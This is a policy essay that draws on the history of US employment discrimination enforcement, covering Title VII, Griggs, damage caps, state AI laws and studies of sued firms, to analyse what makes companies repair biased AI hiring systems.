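# What anti-discrimination enforcement history shows about making firms fix misbehaving AI systems

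## How employment discrimination law is enforced, and what repairing an AI system involves

Employment discrimination law in the United States bars employers from treating workers worse because of traits such as race, sex or age. It consists of statutes, court decisions and agency rules, and its center is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Only a few years before the act, an employer in most of the country could lawfully refuse to hire Black applicants, or could fire a woman because she had married (Dobbin and Kalev, *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*, 2021). Since 1964, workers, federal agencies and judges have tried to make firms change practices they often preferred to keep, and researchers have measured how the firms responded.

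Employers now use AI systems to score résumés, rank applicants and judge performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that these systems can turn away qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that receives discrimination complaints and can sue employers. A misbehaving AI system is a deployed system that treats people unlawfully or harmfully in ways its maker or user did not intend or will not defend. Fixing one costs money, and both the vendor that builds the system and the deployer that uses it on people may find it cheaper to leave the flaw in place. Employers have faced the same choice about whether to fix their own practices for sixty years.

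### From complaint to court

The current text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the EEOC, covers employers with fifteen or more employees, employment agencies and labor unions. An employer may not refuse to hire people, fire them or pay them less because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also may not sort applicants in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities for those reasons. Age and disability discrimination fall under separate statutes that are enforced in much the same way.

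A worker who suspects discrimination must file a charge, a sworn written complaint, with the EEOC before she can sue. She has 180 days from the event, or up to 300 if she started with a state or local agency. The EEOC notifies the employer within ten days and may offer both sides mediation, which usually takes less than three months when it succeeds. If mediation does not settle the charge, an investigator asks the employer for a written answer and personnel files, interviews witnesses and sometimes visits the premises. The agency can subpoena what the employer will not hand over. Investigating and resolving a charge took about 11 months on average in 2023, according to the EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*.

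If the agency finds no reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it dismisses the charge, and the worker has 90 days to sue on her own. If it finds cause, it must try conciliation, an informal negotiation with the employer, before it can sue. If conciliation fails and the agency decides not to sue, the worker gets a notice of her right to sue and again has 90 days to do so. Workers don't have to wait for this process to finish. The EEOC's *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge* says they can generally ask for the notice after 180 days. A worker alleging age discrimination doesn't need the notice and can sue 60 days after filing the charge.

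A court that finds intentional discrimination can order the employer to stop discriminating, hire or reinstate people, and give back pay starting no earlier than two years before the charge was filed. It can also order other "affirmative action as may be appropriate," and judges have used that phrase to require changes in how a firm hires.

Hidden flaws can escape this procedure because it mostly depends on an individual suspecting discrimination, and a rejected applicant rarely knows who else applied or how they fared. A member of the Commission can also file a charge. The early stages are confidential. The EEOC may not publish charges, and anyone who discloses what happened in conciliation without the written consent of the people concerned risks a fine or up to a year in prison. If an employer quietly drops a bad test at that stage, other employers using the same test therefore don't learn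 about the problem.

Enforcement was also weak at first. To get the 1964 bill passed, its sponsors gave up the enforcement powers it had originally granted the EEOC. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that Title VII lacked effective enforcement until Congress let the agency sue in 1972. Dobbin and Kalev cite figures showing that discrimination suits then rose from a few hundred a year to 5,000 a year by 1980. The agency itself now brings few of them. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on the substance of discrimination claims in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. A worker whose charge ends without a settlement will therefore usually have to find her own lawyer.

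The federal government had a separate enforcement system for companies that sold to it. A 1961 order by President Kennedy required these companies to act against race discrimination, and the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) later inspected their personnel records and practices without waiting for complaints.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. For example, a manager might throw out applications from women, or someone might set a screening program to reject everyone over 55. Proving disparate treatment requires showing why the employer acted, and employers seldom write their reasons down.

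Disparate impact does not require a bad motive. It refers to a practice that looks neutral, falls more heavily on a protected group, and is not justified by the needs of the job. The idea comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and the facts of that case closely resemble the purchase of hiring software.

Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the four departments reserved for whites. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two commercially available aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor. Neither test measured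 the ability to learn any particular job at the plant. The company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests. White employees without diplomas who had joined Duke Power before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions.

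The lower courts found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate when it adopted the new requirements. The Supreme Court let that finding stand, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But it ruled against Duke Power because it concluded that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. The law therefore banned practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer could show a business necessity. Duke Power could not show one, since it had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance at the plant. A vice president testified only that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce.

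In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII, with a burden of proof that shifts between worker and employer. The doctrine suits AI systems fairly well because it doesn't require proof of intent, and a model can reject older or Black applicants more often without anyone at the vendor or the deployer meaning it to. Opaque software may not escape the doctrine either, because the statute lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if a worker can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis." Federal policy has recently turned against the doctrine, and in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the EEOC's reading of it unconstitutional. But that opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still lose such cases, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*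 (2026) points out.

### The impact ratio

To argue about disparate impact, people need a number. The usual one is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the employer selects most often:

impact ratio = (share of the group selected) ÷ (share of the most-selected group selected)

Suppose a résumé-screening system handles applications from 200 older people and 200 younger people. It advances 60 of the older applicants and 100 of the younger. The selection rates are 60/200 = 0.30 and 100/200 = 0.50, so the impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

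Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other agencies issued in 1978. With 100 younger applicants advancing, this system advanced 60 older ones, and it would have had to advance 80 to reach 0.8. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, not age, so the rule is used here only as a numerical benchmark. The Guidelines do not bind courts, although employers rely on them widely.

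This is a rough rule of thumb. It ignores how many people applied. If the system had screened ten people in each group and advanced three older and five younger, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than half the time. With 200 people in each group and the same pass rates, chance would do so less than once in ten thousand tries. The ratio can also look acceptable when most people pass. A screen that advances 99% of one group and 90% of another scores 0.91, but it rejects the second group at ten times the rate of the first. A practice with a low ratio can still be lawful if the employer shows that the job requires it. The two tests in *Griggs* were part of a battery that scored about 0.1 by the same measure.

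### Ways to repair a deployed system, and what they cost

Suppose the vendor of that résumé screen accepts that something is wrong. The screen is built around a model, a program that gets its behavior from patterns in past examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. This one learned from the people the vendor's customers had already hired, who were mostly young, so it favors recent graduation dates. An engineer can't simply delete that preference because it isn't written in any line of code. Repair means any change that removes the flaw, and the vendor has several options.

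It can change the data, for example by collecting records of older people who got the job and did well in it, or by removing inputs that reveal age, such as the year of a degree. Useful records will be scarce because the customers hired few older people. Removing inputs often helps less than hoped, because the length of a career or a mention of discontinued software carries much the same information as the graduation year.

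New data has no effect until the vendor retrains the model on it. Retraining takes computing time and engineers' time, and dealing with the results may cost more. A retrained model will score many applicants differently, including people the original flaw never affected, and some of those differences will be new faults that somebody has to find. Accuracy may drop if the discarded inputs did predict something customers cared about, or rise if the old model was turning away good candidates. Customers may also have to pay for new validation. A careful deployer will have evidence that the old version's scores track job performance, as the EEOC has demanded for employment tests since 1970, but that evidence is only weak support for the new version.

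A quicker fix is a correcting layer, which is software that changes what goes into the model or what comes out, such as a filter that removes dates from résumés or a rule that sends borderline rejections to a human recruiter. An engineer might build one in days. But the model itself stays biased, and the layer fails whenever it misses something, such as a mention of thirty years in sales that reveals an applicant's age. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A layer that added points to every Black applicant's score would therefore very likely be illegal, even though it would improve the impact ratio.

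The vendor or the deployer can instead change the threshold, the score an applicant needs to advance, provided it does so for everyone. Suppose a lower threshold lets through 110 of the 200 older applicants and 130 of the 200 younger ones. The ratio becomes 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The change takes minutes, but the deployer now has 240 people to interview instead of 160. If it interviews from the top of the list down and stops when it has filled the job, the older applicants are probably no better off.

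Finally, the vendor can withdraw the product, which takes almost no engineering and certainly removes the flaw. But the vendor loses the income, and its customers must either go back to reading résumés by hand or buy a rival product, neither of which is sure to treat older applicants better.

### Why employers make a useful comparison

Employers and AI companies face similar obstacles to fixing their flaws. Many are large organizations where the people who notice a problem often can't authorize a fix. The flaws are also hard to see from outside. A job applicant, for example, sees only her own rejection. Fixing them costs money and disrupts routines that otherwise work.

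There is also a long record of data on employers, and none of comparable length on AI systems. Under a rule dating from 1966, private companies, currently those with at least 100 employees, have had to file workforce reports with the government, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *What's New in U.S. Employment Reporting Requirements* (2026). The EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending these reports. Such data let researchers compare a firm's workforce before and after a lawsuit or an inspection.

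The main difference between bias in an ordinary company and a flaw in an AI model is how it spreads. In a company, bias varies from person to person. One manager distrusts older applicants and another does not, so someone the first turns away may get a job from the second. Correcting the company means changing the habits of hundreds of people, some of whom will resist. A model's flaw is a single defect copied to every firm that uses the product, so an applicant marked down at one of those firms will be marked down at the others too.

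The tests in *Griggs* were also off-the-shelf products, which weakens the contrast slightly, and they produced the same disparity in at least one case besides Duke Power's. But each employer that used them had to be persuaded or sued separately. An AI vendor can fix a flaw in its model for all its customers in one release, provided it decides to do the work and they install the new version.

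## When repair costs a firm less than leaving the flaw

A company that learns of a flaw in its résumé screen has two bills to compare. One is the cost of repair, C. The other is what it can expect to pay for leaving the flaw alone. That depends on p, the chance in any one year that someone catches the firm and makes it pay, on S, the sum it then pays, and on T, the number of years the system will stay in use. A firm that cares only about money repairs if

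C < p × S × T

Suppose repair costs $4 million, getting caught costs $20 million, and the system has five years left. If the chance of getting caught is 2% a year, the expected cost of leaving the flaw is 0.02 × $20 million × 5, or $2 million, so the firm saves money by leaving it. At 10% a year, the expected cost is $10 million and repair is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 4%. Employers have usually had reason to assume the chance is low, since few discrimination charges become lawsuits and government inspectors reached few federal contractors in any one year.

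The formula is a little crude. It lets the firm pay more than once. If the firm can pay only once, the 10% case comes to about $8.2 million, which doesn't change the decision. Discounting favors leaving the flaw, because the firm pays for repair now and for a lawsuit, if one comes, years later. Legal fees make repair more attractive, since a firm that gets sued pays its lawyers even when it wins, and S leaves those fees out.

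Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, point out that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as missing the guilty does, because it reduces the reward for behaving well. Suppose the firm would still face a 7% yearly chance of a mistaken $20 million judgment after repairing the screen, compared with a 10% chance of a judgment if it left the flaw. Repair would then save only $3 million, so the firm would keep its $4 million.

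### Raising the penalty when detection is rare

If p is low, the obvious remedy is to raise S. The standard rule sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. Suppose a flaw does $1 million of harm a year and enforcers have a 2% chance of catching it. The penalty for a year's harm should then be $50 million, which makes the expected penalty $1 million a year. Over five years that is $5 million, so the firm spends the $4 million on repair. If the harm were half as large, the firm would leave the flaw in place. Under this theory, that is the right result because repair would cost more than the harm it prevented. People who think firms should stop discriminating whatever it costs them will want a higher penalty.

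Jeremy Bentham had essentially this formula in 1789. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker extended it, arguing that because catching offenders costs the public much more than collecting fines, a government could save money by setting fines as high as possible and catching fewer people. A 1% chance of paying $200 million should deter a firm as well as a 10% chance of paying $20 million, with much less spent on inspections. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to set fines that high. A small chance of a huge fine makes people who dislike risk worse off, enormous fines for modest offenses seem unfair, and offenders who face the maximum fine for every offense have no reason to choose a less harmful one.

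A more basic obstacle is that a firm can't pay more than it has, so it will ignore any liability beyond its assets. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay a judgment against it judgment-proof. A vendor worth $10 million with a 2% chance of getting caught each year has an expected loss of at most about $1 million over five years, whether the penalty is $20 million or $2 billion. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem acute among companies selling AI legal services, many of which are young, short of funds, and limit their liability by contract.

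Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, premiums priced to the risk make a firm pay its expected losses in installments. The law has to compel the purchase, because a firm that could never pay a large judgment gains little by insuring against one. The evidence comes from studies of environmental liabilities, which have found that such firms behave differently and that mandates can improve outcomes. An insurer of hiring software would have to estimate how often the software is flawed, which is difficult if nobody has tested it.

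Another way around limited assets is to penalize the risky act rather than the harm. A fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank can be much smaller than a fine for a spill and deter just as well, because the inspector can impose it whether or not the tank leaks. The equivalent here would be a fine for deploying a screen without testing it.

### The 1991 caps on damages

For employment discrimination, Congress has put its own ceiling on S. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 let victims of intentional discrimination recover compensatory damages, which cover losses such as emotional pain, and punitive damages, which punish the employer. But it capped the total for each complaining party according to the employer's size, in what is now section 1981a of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*:

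| Number of employees | Cap per complaining party |
|---|---|
| 15 to 100 | $50,000 |
| 101 to 200 | $100,000 |
| 201 to 500 | $200,000 |
| More than 500 | $300,000 |

These amounts have not changed since 1991, while consumer prices have more than doubled. The judge is not allowed to tell the jury about the caps, so a jury can award a sum that the court then has to cut. The National Women's Law Center's *Damage Caps Make It Too Cheap for Employers to Discriminate*, an advocacy group's case against the caps, describes two workers who each received $50,000 after such a cut. At a very large employer, 67 workers would each have to win the maximum to reach the $20 million in the example above.

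The caps do not apply to back pay, interest on back pay, or money losses the worker has already suffered, since the statute caps only future losses of that kind. They also do not limit claims under section 1981, a Reconstruction-era law that lets workers sue over intentional race discrimination. They do apply to disability claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act, as SHRM, the human resources association, notes. Age claims have their own remedies.

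For AI systems, the biggest gap in remedies is for disparate impact. The 1991 act allows no compensatory or punitive damages for it, so a worker who proves that a neutral-looking screen shut her out can win back pay and a court order but nothing for her distress. Most flaws in hiring models will probably be of this kind, leaving the employer to pay mainly back pay and legal fees. Back pay can add up if the screen kept many people out of jobs, but one rejected applicant's lost wages will rarely justify a $4 million repair.

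### Paying once, and paying until the flaw is gone

Even a large payment may not lead to a repair. Suppose the firm in the 2% example gets caught after two years and pays its $20 million. Repairing the system won't recover that money. With three years left, the expected cost of leaving the flaw is 0.02 × $20 million × 3, or $1.2 million, while repair still costs $4 million, so the firm leaves the flaw. The calculation changes only if getting caught makes the firm easier to catch again, or if the law punishes repeat offenders more heavily. Firms also have less reason to repair a system they will soon retire. If the yearly chance of getting caught is 10%, a firm with five years left repairs, but a firm planning to retire its system in twelve months would be spending $4 million to avoid an expected $2 million.

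Settlements further weaken the threat of payment. Polinsky and Shavell observe that offenders settle because they expect to do better than they would at trial, so the option to settle weakens deterrence unless the state raises penalties to compensate.

When a charge accrues daily until the flaw is fixed, p drops out of the firm's calculation once the authorities know about the flaw. The firm then compares the cost of repair with the daily charge times the days remaining. With three years left, any charge above about $3,650 a day makes the $4 million repair worthwhile. Back pay works partly this way because it grows while the discrimination continues.

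Since January 1, 2026, chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has set penalties of $2,000 to $40,000 a day for continuing violations involving AI systems. Over three years that is $2.2 million to $43.8 million, so whether the penalty would make the firm in this example repair its system depends on the daily amount the court sets. But the law covers few of the flaws discussed here, because its ban on developing or deploying discriminatory AI systems requires intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent.

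The Texas attorney general must also give a firm 60 days' notice, and can't sue if the firm cures the violation in that time and documents how. A firm therefore has a strong reason to repair the flaw once it gets a notice, but almost no reason to do so earlier. If it waits, it spends the $4 million on the repair only if the authorities find the flaw. If the chance of that is 2% a year, it is about 10% over five years, so the expected cost of waiting is $400,000. Even at 10% a year, the expected cost is only about $1.6 million. Under a right to cure, the size of the penalty hardly matters to a firm that is confident it can make the repair in time.

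### Why a firm may prefer not to test

Firms have some control over p. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that decides how easy its product is to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm, knowing that regulators can punish only what they can prove. The vendor makes the product just auditable enough to meet its customers' minimum requirements, because further openness costs money and gives enforcers more evidence. Customers who can't easily switch products don't watch closely, because they could do little with what they found.

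In their worked example, a product with no mitigation has a 60% chance of causing harm. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces this only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The inputs are invented, so these figures illustrate how the incentives interact but don't measure the size of the effects in practice.

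A firm's own tests also produce evidence. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analyzed this problem for firms that police their employees. Monitoring lowers a firm's liability by deterring some wrongdoing, but it also makes the government more likely to learn of the rest, because investigators can subpoena the firm's records. In their example, five employees break the rules if nobody monitors them, and the government detects each violation with probability 1/5. If the penalty is F per detected violation, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. Monitoring cuts the violations to three but raises the chance of detection to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is therefore worse off for having prevented two violations, and increasing F widens the gap.

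A test of an AI system differs in one respect. A résumé screen doesn't improve because someone is measuring it, so testing helps only if the firm repairs what it finds. Let q be the chance that the system is flawed, K the cost of testing it, and J the amount by which a damning test report raises the chance that the firm must pay S for harm already done. A firm that would repair any flaw it found prefers not to look when

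p × S × T < C + (J × S) + K/q

The left side is the expected future cost of a flaw nobody at the firm knows about. The right side is the sum of the repair cost, the extra liability for the past, and the testing cost per flaw found.

Suppose a firm faces the same $4 million repair and $20 million penalty over the same five years, with p at 6% a year. A test costs $200,000, there is a 50% chance that the system has a flaw, and a report of the flaw would raise the firm's chance of paying for past harm by 15 percentage points. Leaving a flaw in place would cost the firm an expected $6 million in penalties. Finding and repairing one would cost an expected $7.4 million: $4 million for the repair, $3 million for the added risk from the report, and $0.4 million for testing ($200,000 divided by the 50% chance of a flaw). The firm would therefore repair a flaw it already knew about, but it is better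 off not testing for one. Without the risk from the report, finding and repairing a flaw would cost $4.4 million, and the firm would test.

If p is 2%, no penalty is large enough. Raising S to $200 million lifts the left side to $20 million and the right side to $34.4 million. A bigger penalty makes an undiscovered flaw more expensive, but it also makes the test report riskier for the firm, and the second effect is larger whenever J is larger than p × T.

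Some evidence suggests that people who build these systems think this way. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study, practitioners said they feared that collecting demographic data and uncovering discrimination without a clear plan to fix it would expose their organizations to legal liability. The study doesn't show how many tests firms skipped because of this fear. The fear has some basis. In cases of intentional discrimination, the 1991 act allows punitive damages only if the employer acted with malice or "reckless indifference" to a worker's rights, and an ignored test report would help the worker's lawyer argue for them.

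### Lower penalties for firms that test, disclose and repair

The law can make it safer for firms to look for flaws by reducing penalties for those that report what they find. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of letting offenders report themselves: enforcers don't have to find them, and the offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The discount need not weaken deterrence much, because the fixed penalty can be set just below the expected one. An offender with a 10% chance of paying $20 million, for example, should be willing to report for a fixed penalty just under $2 million. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company gives prompt notice of an oil spill.

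A firm that has never tested its model has nothing to disclose, so a penalty discount for disclosure must be large enough to pay for testing and repair as well. Arlen and Kraakman favor high penalties that fall, but not to zero, for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The remaining penalty should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that a firm bears the cost of its misconduct even if it polices it well.

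The example shows why a high starting penalty matters. Suppose the law cancels the extra liability that a test report creates if the firm discloses and repairs the flaw. With p at 2% and S at $20 million, the firm still won't test, because testing and repair cost $4.4 million per flaw and ignorance costs $2 million. If S is $200 million, ignorance costs $20 million and the firm tests. The law could then charge a firm that disclosed a flaw as much as $15 million, and the firm would still be better off for having tested. At this rate of detection, neither the higher penalty nor the discount works alone.

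Somebody has to decide whether the firm tested properly. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts may require too little monitoring or too much, though they expect even a badly specified duty to produce some monitoring. They also think lawmakers got the existing discounts wrong, including the federal sentencing guidelines for corporations and the privileges for environmental self-audits that at least 18 states had adopted by the end of 1996.

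Texas goes further than they recommended. Under its AI law, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through testing, including adversarial testing. The clause removes the legal risk of looking for violations, but it doesn't require the firm to disclose or fix what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a firm that found a flaw and left it in place.

Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI act tied a safe harbor from enforcement to impact assessments, but a replacement signed in May 2026 dropped the assessment requirement, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law mostly requires notices, explanations and human review of decisions. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Until 2030, it generally gives firms 60 days to fix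 a violation that can be fixed, but the attorney general can withhold that period from a firm that knowingly broke the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A firm that finds a violation through its own checks and does nothing can therefore lose a grace period it might have kept by never checking.

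## Lawsuits and what sued employers changed

Researchers who followed sued firms found that the largest employers usually had more non-white managers after a discrimination suit, but smaller ones mostly did not. Expensive settlements did little or made matters worse. This suggests that employers weigh more than the money at stake when deciding whether to fix a problem, because otherwise the ones that paid the most would have changed the most.

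### How few complaints reach court

The EEOC sues over only about 0.2% of the charges it receives (Knight, Dobbin and Kalev, *Under the Radar*, 2022). Most people who think they have a case never file a charge. Ellen Berrey, Robert Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen studied ordinary plaintiffs for their 2017 book *Rights on Trial*, using a random sample of about 2,000 cases from 1988 to 2003. The sample included cases that ended very early, which studies of published court opinions miss, according to the American Bar Foundation's 2008 account of the project. Nearly all the plaintiffs were individuals suing for themselves, according to *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (2010), an article on federal cases from the same years.

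Berrey and her coauthors estimated that fewer than 1% of full-time Black workers who say they have experienced discrimination at work have filed a charge. Dobbin and Kalev report in their review that fewer than 3 in 100 of those who file get an outcome that even nominally favors them. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the workers who say they have experienced discrimination get such an outcome. Plaintiffs often lose their jobs, and they run a higher risk of bankruptcy, illness and divorce whether or not they win.

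The suits that reach court are concentrated among a small number of companies. Dougal, Griffin and Hutton (2026), in *Workplace discrimination lawsuits against U.S. public corporations*, matched federal job-discrimination suits filed between 1992 and 2018 to 11,331 public companies. About 73% of the companies never faced one. The 100 companies with the most suits accounted for 49% of the total but only 24% of employment, so size explains only part of the concentration. In the complaints the researchers collected, 50% of plaintiffs alleged discrimination in termination and only 3% in hiring, so the record includes few rejected applicants, the people a biased résumé screen harms.

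### Changes in management after a suit

Knight and colleagues followed 632 firms that settled or lost after the EEOC sued them between October 1997 and September 2006. About 80% of these cases ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. Another 16% settled out of court, and 3% ended in a judgment against the firm. The researchers used the firms' annual workforce reports to the government to track the sex, race and ethnicity of managers at 87,051 establishments (single workplaces, such as a store or an office) between 1987 and 2012.

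The statistical model compares each establishment with itself before and after the suit began. Its fixed effects give every establishment and every year its own baseline, which removes whatever stays constant about a workplace and whatever changes everywhere at once, such as a national rise in the number of Hispanic managers. The model also adjusts for a firm's growth, its federal contracts and the makeup of the workforce in its state and industry. But the sample includes only firms that the EEOC chose to sue. A firm that began to diversify for another reason at about the time of its suit would look like one that the suit had changed.

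Across all the establishments, the odds that a manager belonged to each of six non-white groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian American men and women) rose by 6% to 10% after a suit. When the researchers divided the firms into four groups by number of employees, they found that these gains occurred only in the largest firms, those with 18,439 to 742,860 employees, where all six groups increased their share of management. Firms with 712 to 17,711 employees showed no significant change. In the smallest firms, with 65 to 706 employees, only white men increased their share, while the shares of Black men, Hispanic women and Asian American women fell.

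Within the largest firms, headquarters changed much more than other workplaces. The table gives each group's percentage of managers before a suit and the percentage the model predicts afterwards.

| Group | Headquarters, before | Headquarters, after | Other workplaces, before | Other workplaces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Black women | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
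| Hispanic men | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic women | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Asian American men | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Asian American women | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Summed across the six groups, the non-white share of managers rose from about 7.5% to about 14% at headquarters, and from a little under 14% to a little under 15% at other workplaces. Headquarters started far behind the rest of the firm and roughly caught up, so some of their larger gain may reflect how much room they had to improve. The gains elsewhere also matter more than the percentages suggest. The average outlying workplace had 23 managers, so the change there came to a fraction of one person, but these firms had about 300 workplaces each, so the fractions add up to dozens of people.

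Management share only indirectly measures repair, because a firm can promote more Black employees into management at headquarters and still keep the supervisor or test that led to the lawsuit.

### Resistance, visibility and rival explanations

Knight and colleagues explain the pattern with two opposing forces, managers' resentment and companies' visibility. Managers resent a successful suit as an outsider's attempt to control them, and resent it more when the person who sued is a woman or a person of color. They tend to treat the plaintiff as a troublemaker rather than as evidence of a wider problem. One defense lawyer told Berrey and her coauthors that the client's goal was "to continue doing business in the way that they wanted to." Some managers retaliate, and nearly 60% of the charges the EEOC received in 2020 alleged retaliation. But regulators, investors, reporters and activists watch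 large companies, especially the executives at headquarters, so these companies have a reason to show change, which small firms don't have.

Another possible explanation is that large firms change more because they pay more. Knight and colleagues compared settlements among the largest firms and found that headquarters made similar gains whether or not the settlement required money or a policy change. In other workplaces, non-white groups gained only when the settlement required at least one of the two. The comparison is weak because only 48 of the 172 cases required neither, and some of those may have had terms that the court records did not mention.

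Large firms also have bigger legal and personnel departments, which might be better at carrying out reforms. The study didn't measure these departments, and they are usually at headquarters, so the headquarters result can't rule out this explanation. Bigger departments would explain quite well why outlying workplaces changed only when a settlement required something, but less well why headquarters changed when the settlement required nothing.

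The losses at small firms may also come from the people who sued leaving, rather than from a general backlash. The average firm in the smallest group had 338 employees, or roughly 30 managers if about 9% of employees were managers. If one Black manager sues and then leaves, the share of managers who are Black falls by about three percentage points. The firm may well have retaliated against that manager, but it need not have changed how it treats everyone else.

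Hirsh and Cha's *For Law and Markets* (2018) offers more direct evidence that visibility matters because it examines press coverage itself. The study covers 171 high-profile sex and race discrimination suits that public companies settled between 1997 and 2007. White women, Black women and Black men gained access to management after settlements that drew national media coverage, lowered the company's share price or required policy changes. Costly payouts had no effect or a negative one. The study was observational, and the companies that paid the most may have been the worst offenders. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger S is enough.

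### Effects on other firms in the industry

Lawsuits can also influence employers that haven't been sued. The economist Jonathan Leonard found that Black employment grew faster during the 1970s in parts of the economy where workers had brought more Title VII class actions. Those were favorable years for enforcement. In a review of the economics of antidiscrimination law, Donohue writes that federal law was effective in the decade after 1964, but that findings on later measures are generally less encouraging. Many employers in that first decade still had openly exclusionary practices, which are easier to identify and end than a manager's habits.

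Sheryl Skaggs studied supermarkets, an industry that faced a wave of suits in the 1980s and 1990s. In the year after a store was sued, Black workers became more likely to enter management there. Over the longer run, the sued stores moved toward the industry average, so the suits mostly helped lagging stores catch up. Dobbin and Kalev add in their review that the suits did more for women than for Black workers, and that competitors changed as well as defendants. The trade publication Supermarket News called the Lucky chain's $107.25 million settlement of a sex discrimination case the industry's biggest wake-up call.

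### Share prices and repeat defendants

Investors' reactions seem to matter, but investors rarely react much, which is a problem for this kind of enforcement. Dougal and colleagues measured companies' returns relative to the market over the five days around the filing of a suit. The average loss was between 0.04% and 0.06%. The median loss in market value was about $1.1 million, which may be little more than the expected cost of lawyers and a settlement. A company's first suit lowered its value by about 0.15% on average, but the average reaction was close to zero once a company had already faced eleven or more suits.

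Gider, Renneboog and Zhang found no significant change in stock or bond prices after 5,586 suits filed between 2001 and 2021, according to *Who Cares About Diversity*, the European Corporate Governance Institute's summary of their 2025 study. Households bought about 1% less from the sued companies' brands for three months, then returned to their old habits. Women in research jobs reacted more strongly, and their departure rate rose 24% in the three months after a sex discrimination suit. A firm that depends on scarce researchers might worry more about losing them than about its share price.

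Selmi (2003), in *The Price of Discrimination*, found that large class actions and their settlements generally didn't move the employer's share price. The damages were substantial but too small to matter to a large corporation. He also looked closely at the cases against Texaco, Home Depot and Denny's, and concluded that class actions rarely bring meaningful benefits to the workers in the class. This is consistent with Hirsh and Cha's finding that real gains followed suits that depressed a share price, because such suits are unusual.

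Public embarrassment without a lawsuit has also had limited effects. *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (2025) finds that after public controversies over diversity, companies shifted their hiring toward more diverse recruits, but only slightly and mostly in junior, lower-paid jobs. Unlike most lawsuits, the controversies hurt share prices, but companies that invested more heavily in diversity largely offset the damage.

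A company can also settle, change little and face the same accusation a generation later. The EEOC sued the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch in 1974 for refusing to hire women as brokers, and the firm settled by promising to hire more of them over five years. It never met the hiring targets and nobody seemed to notice, according to Selmi's *Sex Discrimination in the Nineties, Seventies Style*. When women at the firm sued in the 1990s, 5.8% of its brokers were women, about the same as in 1990.

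Dougal and colleagues found this kind of persistence throughout their sample. Lasting differences between firms accounted for about 56% of the variation in the number of suits, and differences between chief executives for about 7%. Hiring a chief executive from outside did not reduce suits. These figures describe accusations rather than proven discrimination, and part of the persistence comes from stable features such as the kind of work a company does. But if a typical suit led a firm to fix the problem, the same firms should not keep being sued to this extent. Repeated suits may have more effect than single ones, although *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) found that government inspections produced more lasting change than lawsuits did.

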